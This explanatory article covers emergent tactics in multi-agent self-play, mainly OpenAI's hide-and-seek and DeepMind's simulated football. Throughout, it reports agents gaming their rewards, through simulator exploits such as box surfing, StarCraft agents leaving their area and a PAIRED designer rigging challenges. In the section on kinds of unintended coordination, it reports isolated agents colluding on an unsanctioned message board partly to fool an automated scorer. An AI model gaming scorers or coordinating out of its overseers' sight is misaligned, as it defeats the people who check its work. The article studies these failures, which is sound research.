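# What emergent team tactics in multi-robot self-play reveal about unintended coordination between AI agents

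## What is self-play, and when is coordination unintended?

In self-play, an AI system learns a game by playing against copies or earlier versions of itself. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) lists Go, chess, poker and video games among the areas where self-play has produced strategies beyond human expertise.

Many of these games set one player against another. In others the players form teams, and each has to learn both how to beat the other team and how to work with its own. The designers usually specify only how to score. They run millions of games and look at what the players end up doing, which has included passing, dividing up work, and exploiting the simulator in ways that nobody had planned.

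Most of the famous "robots" in self-play research exist only in simulation. In *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019) trained footballers that each consist of a sphere with two fixed arms and a box for a head. They can accelerate, turn and jump, and they kick by spinning hard enough to hit the ball with an arm. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained hide-and-seek players that are also spheres. These have no hands, so when one "grabs" a box, the simulator binds the player to the nearest object. Both games run in MuJoCo, a program that computes how bodies move and collide. Tactics from these games are therefore findings about simulated bodies under simulated physics until someone reproduces them on physical robots.

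### One robot, then several

An agent is the program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, such as the controller of a robot that has to push a ball into a goal. Its policy is the learned rule that turns its observations into actions. The policy is usually a neural network that gives each possible action a probability, so the same view of the ball can lead to different moves. The reward is a number that the environment returns after each action, for example 1 when the ball crosses the line and 0 otherwise. An episode is one complete round, which lasts up to 45 seconds in the simulated football and 240 time steps in hide-and-seek. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy over many episodes to increase the total reward. Most methods count later rewards a little less than earlier ones.

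Two training runs of the same code can end in different places, because the network starts from random numbers and the robot's first moves are close to random. The seed is the random starting point of a run, and researchers train with several seeds to learn whether a result repeats. In *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024) trained agents from ten seeds on a small task with a doorway, and only six of the runs converged. Baker and colleagues plot three seeds for hide-and-seek, which is enough to rule out a single lucky run but too few to show how often a rare tactic would appear.

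With several robots the standard description is a Markov game. It has a state, which is the full situation at one moment, and for each player a set of observations, a set of actions and a reward. One step of the game looks like this:

s → (o₁, …, oₙ) → (a₁, …, aₙ) → (r₁, …, rₙ), s′

In state s, player i receives only its own observation oᵢ and picks an action aᵢ according to its policy. The next state s′ depends on all the players' actions and possibly on chance, and each player i gets a reward rᵢ. Each player learns to maximize its own total reward.

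The other players are part of each robot's environment. They are learning too, so the environment keeps changing while the robot adapts to it. *FairTest* (2026), a paper on testing such systems for fairness, describes teammates' learning problems as coupled throughout training. A robot may drop a good move because its teammate hasn't yet learned the matching one.

Coordination also depends heavily on who gets the reward. In *FairTest*'s example chase, each predator's reward is minus its own distance from the prey, so a predator that hangs back to cut off an escape route gets a lower reward, at least for the moment. A team reward gives every member of a team the same score, whoever earned it. In hide-and-seek, every hider receives 1 while all the hiders are out of sight and −1 as soon as a seeker sees any of them, so a hider gains by barricading a door to protect another hider.

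Team rewards create a credit assignment problem. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) explains that when several learners act at once, it can be unclear whose action caused the result. Liu and colleagues describe one way this goes wrong. One player becomes competent first, and its teammate then stops experimenting because its experiments would only get in the way.

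### Where the opponents come from

*Beyond Games* (2023), a review of programs that combine neural networks with tree search, found that many papers use the term *self-play*, but that its meaning varies and there may be no accepted definition. In the broad sense that fits the robot games, self-play means that agents play against current or earlier versions of themselves, or against others in the same learning population.

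Hide-and-seek uses one of the simpler forms of self-play, in which all the players share one policy but each acts on its own observations. Baker and colleagues also gave every player a separate policy and saw the same stages of play, but training took more data.

OpenAI Five, a system for the team video game Dota 2, played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against older ones, according to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). The older opponents guard against a collapse in which the system learns the few tricks that beat its immediate predecessor and forgets how to handle anything else. The danger is greatest in non-transitive games, where strategies beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. A learner that faces only its latest version can switch from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, beating its previous strategy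 each time without getting better at the game overall.

Liu and colleagues trained a population of 32 players at once and drew four at random for each two-a-side match, so each player had many teammates and opponents. When a player's expected win rate against another fell below 0.47, it could copy the stronger player's network and training settings, with random changes to the settings.

Opponents that improve together also keep giving each other new problems to solve. In *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) call this continuing series of problems, which arises without a designer's help, an autocurriculum. Their example is a person alone at a Go board, placing black stones to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is a line of stones around the edge, and after finding it the player has nothing left to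 learn. Adding a second player with white stones turns the same task into a game that people have played for millennia.

The series can circle back to earlier tactics instead of advancing. When it does advance, each new tactic changes the problem for the other side, so the designer sets only the first problem. An emergent tactic is a repeatable behaviour that arises from this training but isn't specified in the reward. The hide-and-seek reward, for example, is based on lines of sight and has no term for boxes, ramps or forts.

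### Two robots and a loose ball

Even in a very small game, the reward can leave open which robot should do what. Two robots on the same team see a loose ball. They choose at the same moment, without exchanging messages, whether to go for it or stay back. Both receive 1 if exactly one goes, no matter which. Both receive 0 if they both go and collide, or if neither goes and they lose the ball.

| | Robot B goes | Robot B stays |
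|---|---|---|
| **Robot A goes** | 0 | 1 |
| **Robot A stays** | 1 | 0 |

In the two perfect solutions, either A always goes and B always stays, or B always goes and A always stays. Each is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies where no player can gain by changing only its own.

In a third equilibrium, each robot tosses a fair coin to decide whether to go. If A goes with probability p and B with probability q, the chance of success is p(1 − q) + q(1 − p), which is one half when p and q are both one half. Neither robot can improve on this alone, because while one tosses its coin, the chance of success is one half whatever the other does.

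However, learning moves the robots away from the coin-flip solution. Suppose B happens to go in only 45% of the early episodes. A then earns 0.55 on average by going and 0.45 by staying, so training pushes A towards going. As A goes more often, staying becomes better for B, so B goes even less. After enough episodes, A always goes and B always stays. If B had instead gone in 55% of the early episodes, the roles would be swapped. The reward does not determine which robot goes, so we should expect both outcomes across many seeds.

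This assumes that the robots can learn to act differently from each other. Two robots with one shared policy and the same view must go with the same probability p, so their chance of success is 2p(1 − p), which never exceeds one half. To do better, they need something that tells them apart, such as a shirt number or their distance from the ball. The rule "the nearer robot goes" would work, and so would "the farther robot goes". The second rule looks absurd to a person, but it earns the same reward unless the designer also penalizes delay.

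Cigler and Faltings study a close relative of this game in *Decentralized Anti-coordination Through Multi-agent Learning*, where two players compete for a resource that only one can use. This game also has three equilibria. Two are efficient but unfair, because the same player always wins, and the mixed one is fair but wasteful. To avoid this tradeoff, they let both players see a random whole number. The number has no built-in meaning, but the players learn who takes the resource when a 3 comes up and who takes it when a 7 does, and the outcome becomes fairer as the range of numbers grows. With a loose ball and a team reward, fairness is no longer an issue, since both robots get the same reward whoever goes. Which robot goes is then just a convention, meaning one of several equally good ways to coordinate, settled by chance or history.

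Conventions work well inside the group that formed them. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) describes hypothetical robots that learn by self-play to avoid each other by swerving. Each training run settles at random on left or right, so robots from separate runs crash half the time. The same holds for the loose ball if robots A and B come from different runs. Half of such pairs succeed in every episode and the other half fail in every episode, whereas a pair of coin-tossers succeeds in about half of its episodes.

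Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) ran such an experiment with ten levers in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*. Two players each pull a lever and score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Strangers who each pick a 1-point lever at random match one time in nine and average about 0.11 points, so the 0.9 lever is the sensible choice for them. Agents trained together by self-play learned to choose the same 1-point lever and scored the full point, but they failed entirely to coordinate with agents from other training runs. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) states that self-play often produces arbitrary conventions that work only among agents trained together.

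Training data can also teach models a convention. Hammond and colleagues trained one language model to follow American driving rules, under which cars move right to let an ambulance pass, and another to follow Indian rules, under which they move left. The mixed pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

Arbitrary choices matter within a team but not between two opponents. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, all optimal policies are interchangeable, as Treutlein and colleagues note, so it makes no difference which one a run finds.

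### Three kinds of unintended coordination

Unintended coordination is joint behaviour that the designers neither specified nor expected. The phrase covers three situations that have rather little in common.

In one kind of case, the designers give a team reward because they want cooperation, and the robots cooperate in a way the designers didn't expect. For example, the robots might always send the farther player to the ball. Such a tactic may be clumsy or ingenious, and it may fail with new partners, but nobody would call the cooperation itself a fault.

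Another is the joint use of a flaw. An exploit is a tactic that scores by using a flaw in the environment, the scoring or an opponent. Teams can do this together, as when hide-and-seek seekers rode on top of boxes because the simulator let them push themselves along without touching the ground. Altmann and colleagues explain how a system can depart from its designer's intention. The designer has a behaviour of the whole system in mind but has to specify it as separate rewards and observations for each agent, so every agent can satisfy its own part while the system as a whole violates the intention. In one of their examples, two agents must collect coins in as few steps as possible. One heads for a coin that the other will reach first, then follows its partner from coin to coin and collects nothing. In another, two agents reach a doorway at the same moment and block each other permanently.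 These failures aren't exploits, and they produce visibly poor results. The same kind of mismatch is much easier to miss in an exploit because the agents score highly.

The remaining situation is coordination between agents that were meant to act independently. Hammond and colleagues distinguish settings where people want AI systems to cooperate from settings where they don't, such as markets, and call unwanted cooperation collusion. Developers need not intend it, since a learning system may find that colluding increases its reward. In tacit collusion, rivals keep prices high without an agreement or any communication. Collusion can also happen outside markets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate on an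 unsanctioned message board. The agents used it partly to look for ways to fool an automated scorer, so this case also involves a flaw.

Forecasting is a different task in each situation. When designers ask for teamwork, the forecaster can tell from the reward that some division of labour will help. In the loose-ball case, the forecaster can confidently predict that exactly one robot will go for the ball, but not which one. Exploits are harder to foresee because the forecaster has to know about the flaw, and designers normally fix the flaws they know about. The practical substitute for forecasting is to search the simulator and scoring rules for gaps before training starts. When agents are meant to act independently, the forecaster has to ask whether they would gain by coordinating and whether anything connects them, such as a shared file, a visible price or a common origin.

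Each kind of coordination also has to be detected differently. Teammates are expected to coordinate, so the question is whether they respond to each other or merely chase the same ball. The score can't show whether a team is using an exploit, so someone has to check how it earned the points. Among agents meant to be independent, any influence of one on another matters, even if no single agent has broken a rule. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on collusion between language models in simulated markets, cites earlier work on this possibility and lists how to distinguish harmful collusion from useful cooperation as an open problem.

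Matching behaviour is weak evidence that agents influence each other. Hammond and colleagues point out that two AI agents' decisions can become correlated through a common cause as well as through communication, and copies of one model share nearly everything. Two robots running the same policy on the same view of a loose ball might both go for it every time, so their actions would match perfectly but they would never win the ball.

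## What did the hide-and-seek agents do that their designers did not expect?

In 2019 Baker and colleagues at OpenAI set up games of hide-and-seek between simulated players to see whether competition alone would lead them to use objects as tools. The players got no reward for touching a box or climbing a ramp. They nevertheless built forts, used ramps to break into them, and eventually crossed the arena standing on boxes, which the researchers had not expected. In a side experiment, hiders who had to protect food also did so in a way the researchers had not planned for.

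### The rules of the game

Each episode put one to three hiders against one to three seekers in a square arena with a random layout of immovable walls and rooms. The arena also held ramps and movable boxes, some long enough to serve as walls. Players on either team could drag these objects or lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object could unlock it. A player could see objects and other players only if they were in front of it and in its line of sight. Teammates could not send messages, so they had to coordinate by watching each other and the objects.

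An episode lasted 240 time steps. For the first 40% of it, or 96 steps, the seekers could not move and nobody earned anything, which gave the hiders time to run away or rearrange the arena. That left 144 steps that counted. At each of these, the hiders earned 1 each while all of them were hidden and −1 otherwise, and the seekers earned the opposite. If at least one hider is visible for v of the 144 steps, each hider's total is

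(144 − v) − v = 144 − 2v

A hider can therefore score at most 144, if no seeker ever sees any hider. If the seekers break into a fort with 50 steps left and keep a hider in view until the end, the score drops to 44.

A team of three hiders loses as much reward when one of them is visible as when all three are, so a fort that shelters only two gains the team nothing while the third is in view. The hiders also have to learn from delayed rewards. Moving a box at step 20 earns them nothing until step 97 at the earliest.

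### Six stages of play

The players moved aimlessly at first. The hiders soon learned to run away and the seekers learned to chase them. After about 25 million episodes the hiders began to build forts by pushing boxes together or against walls and locking them. After another 75 million episodes the seekers learned to push a ramp against the fort, climb it and jump in.

The hiders countered this after only 10 million more episodes. They used the preparation time to drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there, so the seekers could no longer bring them to the fort. Baker and colleagues thought this would be the last stage, since the seekers seemed to have no other tool.

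The next stage appeared roughly 270 million episodes later, at about 380 million in total. The seekers learned to bring a box to one of the locked ramps, climb the ramp, step onto the box and ride it to the fort. The researchers called this box surfing. The hiders eventually responded by locking the boxes in advance, which prevented the seekers from riding them.

The researchers had predicted running, chasing and forts, and none of the first four stages surprised them, according to Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, which is based partly on interviews with them. The article puts box surfing at almost 390 million episodes, slightly later than the study does, and the defence against it at 458 million.

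| Stage | New tactic | Total episodes | Researchers' reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Running and chasing | Early in training | Predicted |
| 2 | Hiders build forts | About 25 million | Predicted |
| 3 | Seekers climb in with ramps | About 100 million | Not surprised |
| 4 | Hiders lock the ramps far away | About 110 million | Not surprised, and thought it was the last stage |
| 5 | Seekers surf on boxes | About 380 million | Surprised |
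| 6 | Hiders lock the boxes in advance | About 458 million | Had not expected a further stage |

The last column relies on what the researchers said after they knew the outcome. Lehman, Clune and colleagues note in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) that hindsight bias leads people to overestimate how predictable an event was. The claim that the first four stages were unsurprising therefore deserves more caution than the admission that the fifth was a surprise. Bowen Baker, one of the researchers, told Quanta Magazine, "We were definitely surprised by things like that, like box surfing". OpenAI wrote in its post on the study that it had not known the environment supported some of the strategies.

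Someone had to watch what the players did with the objects to identify these stages, because the scores alone would not have revealed them. One team's gain is always the other team's loss, and a good counter-tactic can bring both teams' scores back to roughly where they were before. OpenAI notes that in games with several learners, a flat reward can mean that both sides are improving evenly or that neither is improving.

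A comparison with agents trained without an opponent supports the claim that competition produced the forts. Baker and colleagues rewarded these agents for reaching situations they had rarely been in before. The agents moved the boxes around without any apparent purpose, and they did less with the objects as more details of the arena counted towards novelty.

The researchers then tested how far the skills carried over to new tasks. Agents that had played hide-and-seek did better on many of the tasks than agents that had not, but only slightly. This puzzled OpenAI, because the agents could clearly move boxes precisely when building a fort. It suspected that they had learned their skills in a tangled form that further training could not easily separate and reuse. The tests give little evidence that a team that builds a fort has a general understanding of shelter, although an observer could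 easily credit it with one.

### Why a player could ride a box

A person standing on a crate can't drag it across a real floor. The crate pulls back on the person as hard as the person pulls on it, so the two forces cancel out for the person and crate together. To move both, the person needs to push against something else, such as the floor or a wall.

The simulated players did not have this problem. A player moved by applying a force directly to its own body, and it could do this whether or not it was touching the ground. Nothing received an opposite push, so the player moved as if it had a small rocket engine. A grab could also bind the player to an object that it was standing on. When a player on top of a box grabbed it and pushed itself forward, the force therefore moved both of them:

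F − friction = (m_player + m_box) × acceleration

Here F is the force that the player applies to itself. If F exceeds the maximum friction between the box and the floor, the box slides with the player on top.

Both rules were reasonable shortcuts for players that are spheres without legs or hands. They work roughly as expected when a player stays on the ground and drags a box. They cause problems only when a player gets on top of a box, and the boxes were too high to climb without a ramp.

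The hiders' defence against ramps did not prevent this. Locking a ramp at the edge of the arena kept it away from the fort, but the seekers could still bring a box to the ramp and climb from one onto the other. A seeker on top of a box could move around and look over the fort's walls, so it could earn its reward without getting inside.

Box surfing can count as a clever use of tools or as a bug, depending on the purpose of the experiment. Quanta Magazine describes it as an innovative use of tools. Baker and colleagues list it among the ways the agents exploited small inaccuracies in the environment, but they also count it as one of their six stages. It is good evidence that competition can keep producing new tactics long after the designers think the game is finished, but it is useless as a skill for a real robot, which has to push against something to move.

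### How the hiders shared the work

The hiders had 96 steps in the preparation phase to build a fort, deal with the ramps and, in the last stage, lock the boxes as well. Sharing the work should help, although two hiders won't necessarily lock twice as many boxes as one.

Suppose one hider locks 4 boxes on average, two hiders lock 5 between them, and three lock 6. Each hider then locks 2.5 boxes in a pair and 2 in a trio. This could happen if a single hider already gets to most of the boxes worth locking, which leaves less for the others to do.

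In that case additional hiders would get more done, but this alone wouldn't show that they took account of each other. Two hiders who ignored each other would also lock more boxes than one, unless they always went for the same box. Better evidence would be a hider changing its plan when it sees its teammate heading for a particular ramp. This is like the loose-ball problem. If two ramps need locking and both hiders run to the same one, the seekers can use the other.

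In a simpler, single-room version of the game, Baker and colleagues saw one hider pass a box to its teammate. This is stronger evidence of teamwork, because passing a box is useful only if the teammate uses it. The hiders got no direct reward for passing and could arrange it in advance only through training. We can't tell from a single example how often this happened or how much the team gained from it.

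### The food that the hiders had to protect

In another variant of the game, the hiders had to protect food from the seekers. The researchers hoped the hiders would build a large fort around the food. Instead, during the preparation phase, while the seekers still could not move, the hiders pushed them into a corner and walled them in.

Walling in the seekers protects the food as well as walling in the food does, because either way there is a wall between them. It can also take much less material. Suppose the food is spread over a square 4 metres wide and the seekers fit into a square 1.5 metres wide. A fort around the food, built in the open, needs 16 metres of wall. A pen around the seekers, built in a corner, needs only 3 metres of new wall because two sides are already there.

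The designers had immobilized the seekers to give the hiders a head start, but this also meant that the hiders could push the seekers around without resistance. Locking the seekers away would also be useful in ordinary hide-and-seek, but the food game made this strategy easier to find or more rewarding.

The hiders protected the food, as their reward required. They did not exploit an error in the physics, and no rule barred them from interfering with the seekers. Their behavior was not a malfunction, but it defeated the purpose of the variant, which was to get the hiders to build something large.

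### The other flaws in the simulator

The agents also found flaws that did not become stages of the published game. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising results in machine learning, describes early versions in which the arena had no outer boundary. The hiders grabbed a wall panel and ran away indefinitely, holding it between themselves and the seekers. The researchers put walls around the play area and added a penalty for going too far outside it.

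It is unclear how common this was. Dharna and colleagues write that the hiders would always win this way. The technology site Packt Hub, which summarized OpenAI's own list of exploits in 2019, reports that hiders ran off with a box in rare cases. Both can be true if hiders learned the trick in only a few training runs and then won every time in those runs, or if the two accounts refer to different versions of the arena.

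The agents also exploited flaws in the physics engine. If hiders pushed a ramp into a corner of the arena at the right angle, it went through the wall and the seekers could never use it again, which made this more thorough than locking the ramp. Seekers discovered that they could launch themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle.

Such errors are common because a simulator calculates movement in small time steps. Solid objects can overlap slightly between steps, and the program then has to push them apart. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which simulated soft robots evolved to get free energy from this correction. The simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer parts, to save computation. Over many generations, the robots shrank to a few parts, sank into the ground between steps, and used the force that pushed them back out to vibrate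 across the floor. The researchers had to set a minimum size and change how the simulator handled contact with the ground.

As in hide-and-seek, the designers' mistake was to rely on the simulator to enforce a physical law that it enforced only approximately. This case involved no self-play or opponent, but competition adds pressure to find such errors because a losing team can gain a lot from one.

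### Which of these tactics were unintended coordination?

The designers had hoped for running, chasing and fort building. Using ramps and locking them away were also legitimate tactics, and the researchers say these did not surprise them. A team reward is meant to encourage several hiders to split this work, but the details can still be unplanned, as when one hider passed a box to another.

The hiders' treatment of the seekers in the food game is the clearest example of wanted cooperation taking an unexpected form. It is close to an exploit, because it depended on the rule that immobilized the seekers. But fixing it would require a new rule about what players may do to each other, while fixing box surfing would mean making the existing physics work as intended.

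Box surfing, endless running, launching off ramps and pushing ramps through walls were all exploits, but they were not necessarily coordinated. One seeker can bring a box to a ramp, climb up and surf to the fort alone. Its teammates benefit because every seeker receives a reward of 1 when any of them sees a hider. In the last stage, the hiders locked the boxes, which was an ordinary defence against an exploit. The researchers failed to expect it only because they had not expected the surfing.

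A clearer example of a team exploit comes from StarCraft II, a war game in which researchers let a separate learning agent control each soldier in a small army. Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues that rewards were rising and training seemed to be going as planned. When the researchers looked at the battles, they found that the agents had learned to run out of the area in which they had control. The game's built-in AI then took over the army and fought the battle rather well. The researchers changed the boundary so that this no longer worked.

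The remaining kind of unintended coordination, between agents that were meant to act independently, doesn't occur in hide-and-seek. Teammates were supposed to work together, and the opposing teams had no reason to collude because any point one team gained was a point the other lost.

It can occur in games with a different reward structure. Dharna and colleagues describe PAIRED, a training method in which a third agent designs challenges for two players, the antagonist and the protagonist. The designer's reward is the antagonist's score minus the protagonist's, which is meant to produce challenges that are solvable but that the protagonist hasn't mastered yet. The antagonist also benefits from a larger difference, and the protagonist from a smaller one.

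When the researchers tried this with simulated robots, the third agent set the challenges by changing the forces on a robot's joints as it moved. The agent appeared to recognize which player it was challenging. It made the task easy for the antagonist and applied much stronger forces to the protagonist, which widened the gap between their scores but taught the protagonist nothing useful. The researchers never fully established how it told the players apart. The two players may have begun to move differently, and the antagonist may even have learned to return to positions that identified it.

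In PAIRED, two agents gained when the same number rose, and one of them could help the other. Neither is true of the opposing teams in hide-and-seek. Adding a reward that both teams could increase together, such as one for long games, would be enough to give hiders and seekers a reason to collude.

Agents can also learn to withhold information from competitors in ways that nobody planned. Lehman and colleagues report an experiment in which groups of small wheeled robots, both real and simulated, evolved under selection for finding food and avoiding poison. Each robot had a blue light that the others could see. When the robots competed with each other, the researchers expected them to keep their lights off after finding food. Some robots instead switched their lights on but drove behind the food so that the others couldn't see the lights. As with the food in hide-and-seek, the robots met the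 requirement by changing their positions, while the researchers had expected a different action.

### Later versions of the game

Kamal, Niazi and Afzal (2023) have since obtained some of the same behaviour in *Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem*. They let the players fly and again saw chasing and fort building. They report that the hiders learned to build shelters after 2.3 million steps instead of 25 million. But the original study's 25 million were episodes of 240 steps each, or 6 billion steps in all, so these figures don't establish that learning was ten times faster.

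*AgentGarten* (2026) describes a version with one hider and one seeker, each controlled by a pretrained AI model instead of learning from scratch. The players saw the arena only through generated images and moved by writing short computer programs. The hider prepared the arena first, then the seeker took over. After every round of five games, each side reviewed what it had tried and wrote down lessons for the next round. The hiders built a shelter by round 4, within 20 games, and the seekers used a ramp to cross a wall by round 10, within 50 games. In one game a seeker jumped from a ramp and fell short, then moved the ramp closer to the wall and tried again.

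As the researchers point out, this is not a fair comparison of learning speed, because the pretrained model had already learned a great deal about objects and tools. Its training data may even have included accounts of the 2019 experiment, which would make forts and ramps obvious things to try. Still, the results show that these two tactics can reappear with a very different kind of player and hardly any practice. *AgentGarten* does not highlight box surfing, and each side had only one player, so there was no teamwork to observe.

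## How did simulated football players learn to play as a team?

DeepMind researchers published two studies of simulated two-a-side football, the first using players with very simple bodies and the second using players with humanlike ones. In both, the players chased the ball at first but later spread out and passed, although they got no reward for passing. The researchers were hoping to see this teamwork, unlike the box surfing in hide-and-seek.

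### A game without a "pass" button

The players in the 2019 study by Liu and colleagues are the spheres with two arms described earlier. Every 0.05 seconds, each player receives 93 numbers describing its own movement, the ball, the goals and the other three players, and then chooses its next movement. It can make up to 900 choices in a match, which ends early if a team scores. The researchers turned off collisions between players to avoid writing rules about fouls.

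To pass in this game, a player has to approach the ball from the right side and spin so that an arm sends it towards a place its teammate can reach. The teammate has to get there too, and the two can't exchange messages. Some other football simulators, including Google Research Football, offer passing as a ready-made action, according to *R2D-RL* (2026), a paper that presents its own simulator.

Liu and colleagues had each player learn separately, using its own observations and rewards. Some earlier researchers had instead relied on a shared component during training, such as one network that judged the whole team's actions.

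### Rewards for running and kicking

A player that moves at random rarely scores, so a reward for goals alone gives it little to learn from. Liu and colleagues therefore added two helper rewards that a player could earn at every step. One was the player's speed in the direction of the ball, or zero if the player was moving away. The other was the ball's speed towards the centre of the opponents' goal. With these rewards, the players started to beat a randomly moving opponent almost immediately.

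The total reward at each step was a weighted sum:

r = α₁ × (goal scored) − α₂ × (goal conceded) + α₃ × (own speed towards ball) + α₄ × (ball's speed towards goal)

Neither helper reward includes a term for teamwork, and the one for running discourages it. If two teammates run at the same ball, both collect the reward, while a player who moves into space to receive a pass gets nothing until the ball arrives and the pass proves useful. The researchers knew that badly scaled helper rewards would produce bad play, so they used match results to set the weights instead of choosing them by hand.

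### Why the players stopped chasing the ball

The population of 32 players learned on two levels. Each player adjusted its network to earn more of its own weighted reward. A player that lost too often could also copy a stronger one, including its training settings, such as the reward weights α₁ to α₄.

To decide who was stronger, the researchers used Elo ratings, which come from chess and depend only on match results. The expected win rate of player i against player j is

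1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400))

where Rᵢ and Rⱼ are their ratings. The threshold for copying, 0.47, corresponds to a deficit of about 21 points. Each setting had an even chance of coming along with the stronger player's network. A player could collect any amount of running reward without improving its rating if its team lost.

A made-up example shows how this can turn selfish rewards into teamwork. Suppose a player's teammate is about to reach the ball. If the player also runs at the ball for the next five seconds, it earns 5 units of running reward, and its team has a 10% chance of scoring. If it moves into space instead, it earns no running reward but the chance of scoring rises to 15%. Let a goal have a weight of 1 and running a weight of w. Then

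- chasing is worth 5w + 0.10
- moving into space is worth 0.15

With w = 0.02, chasing is worth 0.20 and the player learns to chase, but with w = 0.005 it is worth only 0.125 and the player learns to move into space. The second player is also the better teammate, so it wins more matches, and other players copy both its behavior and its low value of w. This can happen without any reward for passing, as long as teams that pass win more often and winning determines which weights get copied.

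The running reward is still useful at the beginning, because a player that can't reach the ball gains nothing from standing in a good position and may never learn that good positions exist. We should expect the reward's weight to decline after that.

The relative weight of the running reward fell quickly. The weight on conceding goals dropped towards zero at first, then recovered towards the end of training. Liu and colleagues interpret this as the players learning to score before they learned to defend.

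The players' time horizon also changed. In one version of the training, each reward had its own discount factor, which set how much less a later reward counted. With a factor of 0.99 per step, a goal five seconds away is worth 37% of an immediate one, and with 0.999 it is worth 90%. A pass usually leads to a reward only after some delay, so a player that gives little weight to later rewards has little reason to pass. During training, the factors for goals and for moving the ball towards goal rose, while the players came to value running to the ball only over the next few moments.

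This explanation fits the timing, but the study didn't test it separately. Liu and colleagues compared several versions of their method, but none combined the helper rewards with fixed weights, so we can't tell from their results whether the players would have learned to pass anyway.

### From chasing to long passes

Liu and colleagues tracked several match statistics during training. The players' average speed towards the ball rose sharply early on, then gradually declined. The share of time that teammates spent at least 5 metres apart fell at first, while both crowded around the ball, and rose later. The turning point came at around 5 billion training steps, out of as many as 80 billion.

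The researchers counted a pass whenever two teammates touched the ball consecutively, and an interception whenever an opponent touched it next. By this count, passes did not become more common overall. But the count also includes teammates who happen to touch the ball in turn while scrambling for it, which probably happened a lot in the early matches.

Passes of more than 10 metres are harder to produce by scrambling. These rose sharply, while interceptions over the same distance stayed flat, and by the end the two were equally common. That is better than chance for the passing team, because a player has one teammate and two opponents. If a long ball were equally likely to reach any of them, interceptions would be twice as common as passes.

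In the recorded matches, players repeatedly crossed the ball from the sideline to a teammate in the centre, who often changed direction in advance to receive it. The researchers also found that players' choices depended more on their teammate's position as training progressed.

### A test of passing

Match statistics can't tell us what a player would do if passing were clearly the best option, because such situations may be rare. Liu and colleagues therefore set one up. One player had the ball, with both opponents in front of it in the middle of the pitch. Its teammate stood on either the left or the right. The researchers ran this 100 times for each side with the same player at two points in its training, and counted the passes and interceptions in the first 100 time steps, or five seconds. These are the counts that Liu and colleagues report:

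| Stage of training | Position of teammate | Passes | Interceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 billion steps | Left | 0 | 100 |
| 5 billion steps | Right | 31 | 90 |
| 80 billion steps | Left | 76 | 24 |
| 80 billion steps | Right | 56 | 27 |

Across both sides, passes rose from 31 to 132 and interceptions fell from 190 to 51. The early figures for the right side add up to more than 100 because one trial can contain several passes or interceptions. In one late trial, the player passed to its teammate and got the ball straight back, a move human footballers call a one-two.

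According to the researchers, early in training the player always tried to dribble past the opponents, wherever its teammate stood. Yet the table lists 31 successful passes when the teammate was on the right, presumably because the ball sometimes ran loose and the teammate got to it first. Since a pass counted in the table need not be deliberate, the sharp rise in passes on both sides is more telling than the early count.

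The late player was also noticeably better at passing to the left than to the right. Nothing in the rules favours one side, so this may be a quirk the player picked up in training. The table includes only one player, so we don't know how much such quirks varied between players.

### The same game with a fixed reward

Two years later, Samtani, Leiva and Ruiz-del-Solar at the University of Chile taught players the same game with a much simpler procedure. In *Learning to Play Soccer From Scratch* (2021), they first trained a player alone with a ball and a goal, then a second player against the first, and finally a team of two against two players from the one-on-one stage. These opponents had never had a teammate and couldn't take one into account, a weakness the new team could exploit.

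Their reward also gave players credit for approaching the ball and moving it towards the opponents' goal, but its weights stayed fixed. A goal was worth about ten times as much as reaching the ball for the first time. Long passes still eventually became as common as long interceptions, as they had in the DeepMind study. This suggests that players can learn to pass without evolving reward weights, provided that the designer makes goals important enough from the start. The evolution used in 2019 could find a suitable balance automatically.

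The Chilean results show less clearly what teamwork looks like. In Samtani and colleagues' study, the teams that passed more ran towards the ball faster than the teams that passed less, and did not spend more time spread out. In the DeepMind study, players had spread out more and chased the ball less as they began to make long passes. Neither spreading out nor chasing less is therefore a reliable sign of teamwork on its own. Samtani and colleagues also describe their players' coordination as less explicit than in the DeepMind study.

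They report that their method needed fewer than 40 million interactions with the game, compared with at least 40 billion for DeepMind's. This probably overstates the reduction, because Liu and colleagues counted the moments of play that a learner had processed, which were drawn from a store of past matches. Liu and colleagues note that the number of steps actually played was much lower.

### Players with 56 joints

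Liu, Lever and colleagues (2021) replaced the spheres, which glide across the pitch, with humanoid bodies that have 56 joints and must learn to walk. *Science Robotics* published the study, *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football*, in 2022. Every 0.03 seconds, a player chooses a target position for each joint. Players move by pushing against the pitch with their feet, so they can't use the shortcut that let hide-and-seek players ride on boxes. Football players can also collide, jostle and fall over.

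DeepMind's *From motor control to embodied intelligence* describes earlier work in which humanoids at first twitched at random and quickly fell, and those that eventually learned to move did so in bizarre ways. To avoid this, the researchers split the football players' training into three stages.

The researchers cut an hour and three quarters of motion recordings of people playing football into 1,245 snippets of 4 to 8 seconds. They trained a separate policy to reproduce the movement in each snippet, then trained a single network to imitate all of these policies. This network takes a code of 60 numbers, which represents a short intended movement, and converts it into joint actions. From then on the network stayed fixed, and the players only had to learn which codes to send. Even a random code produced movement that looked human.

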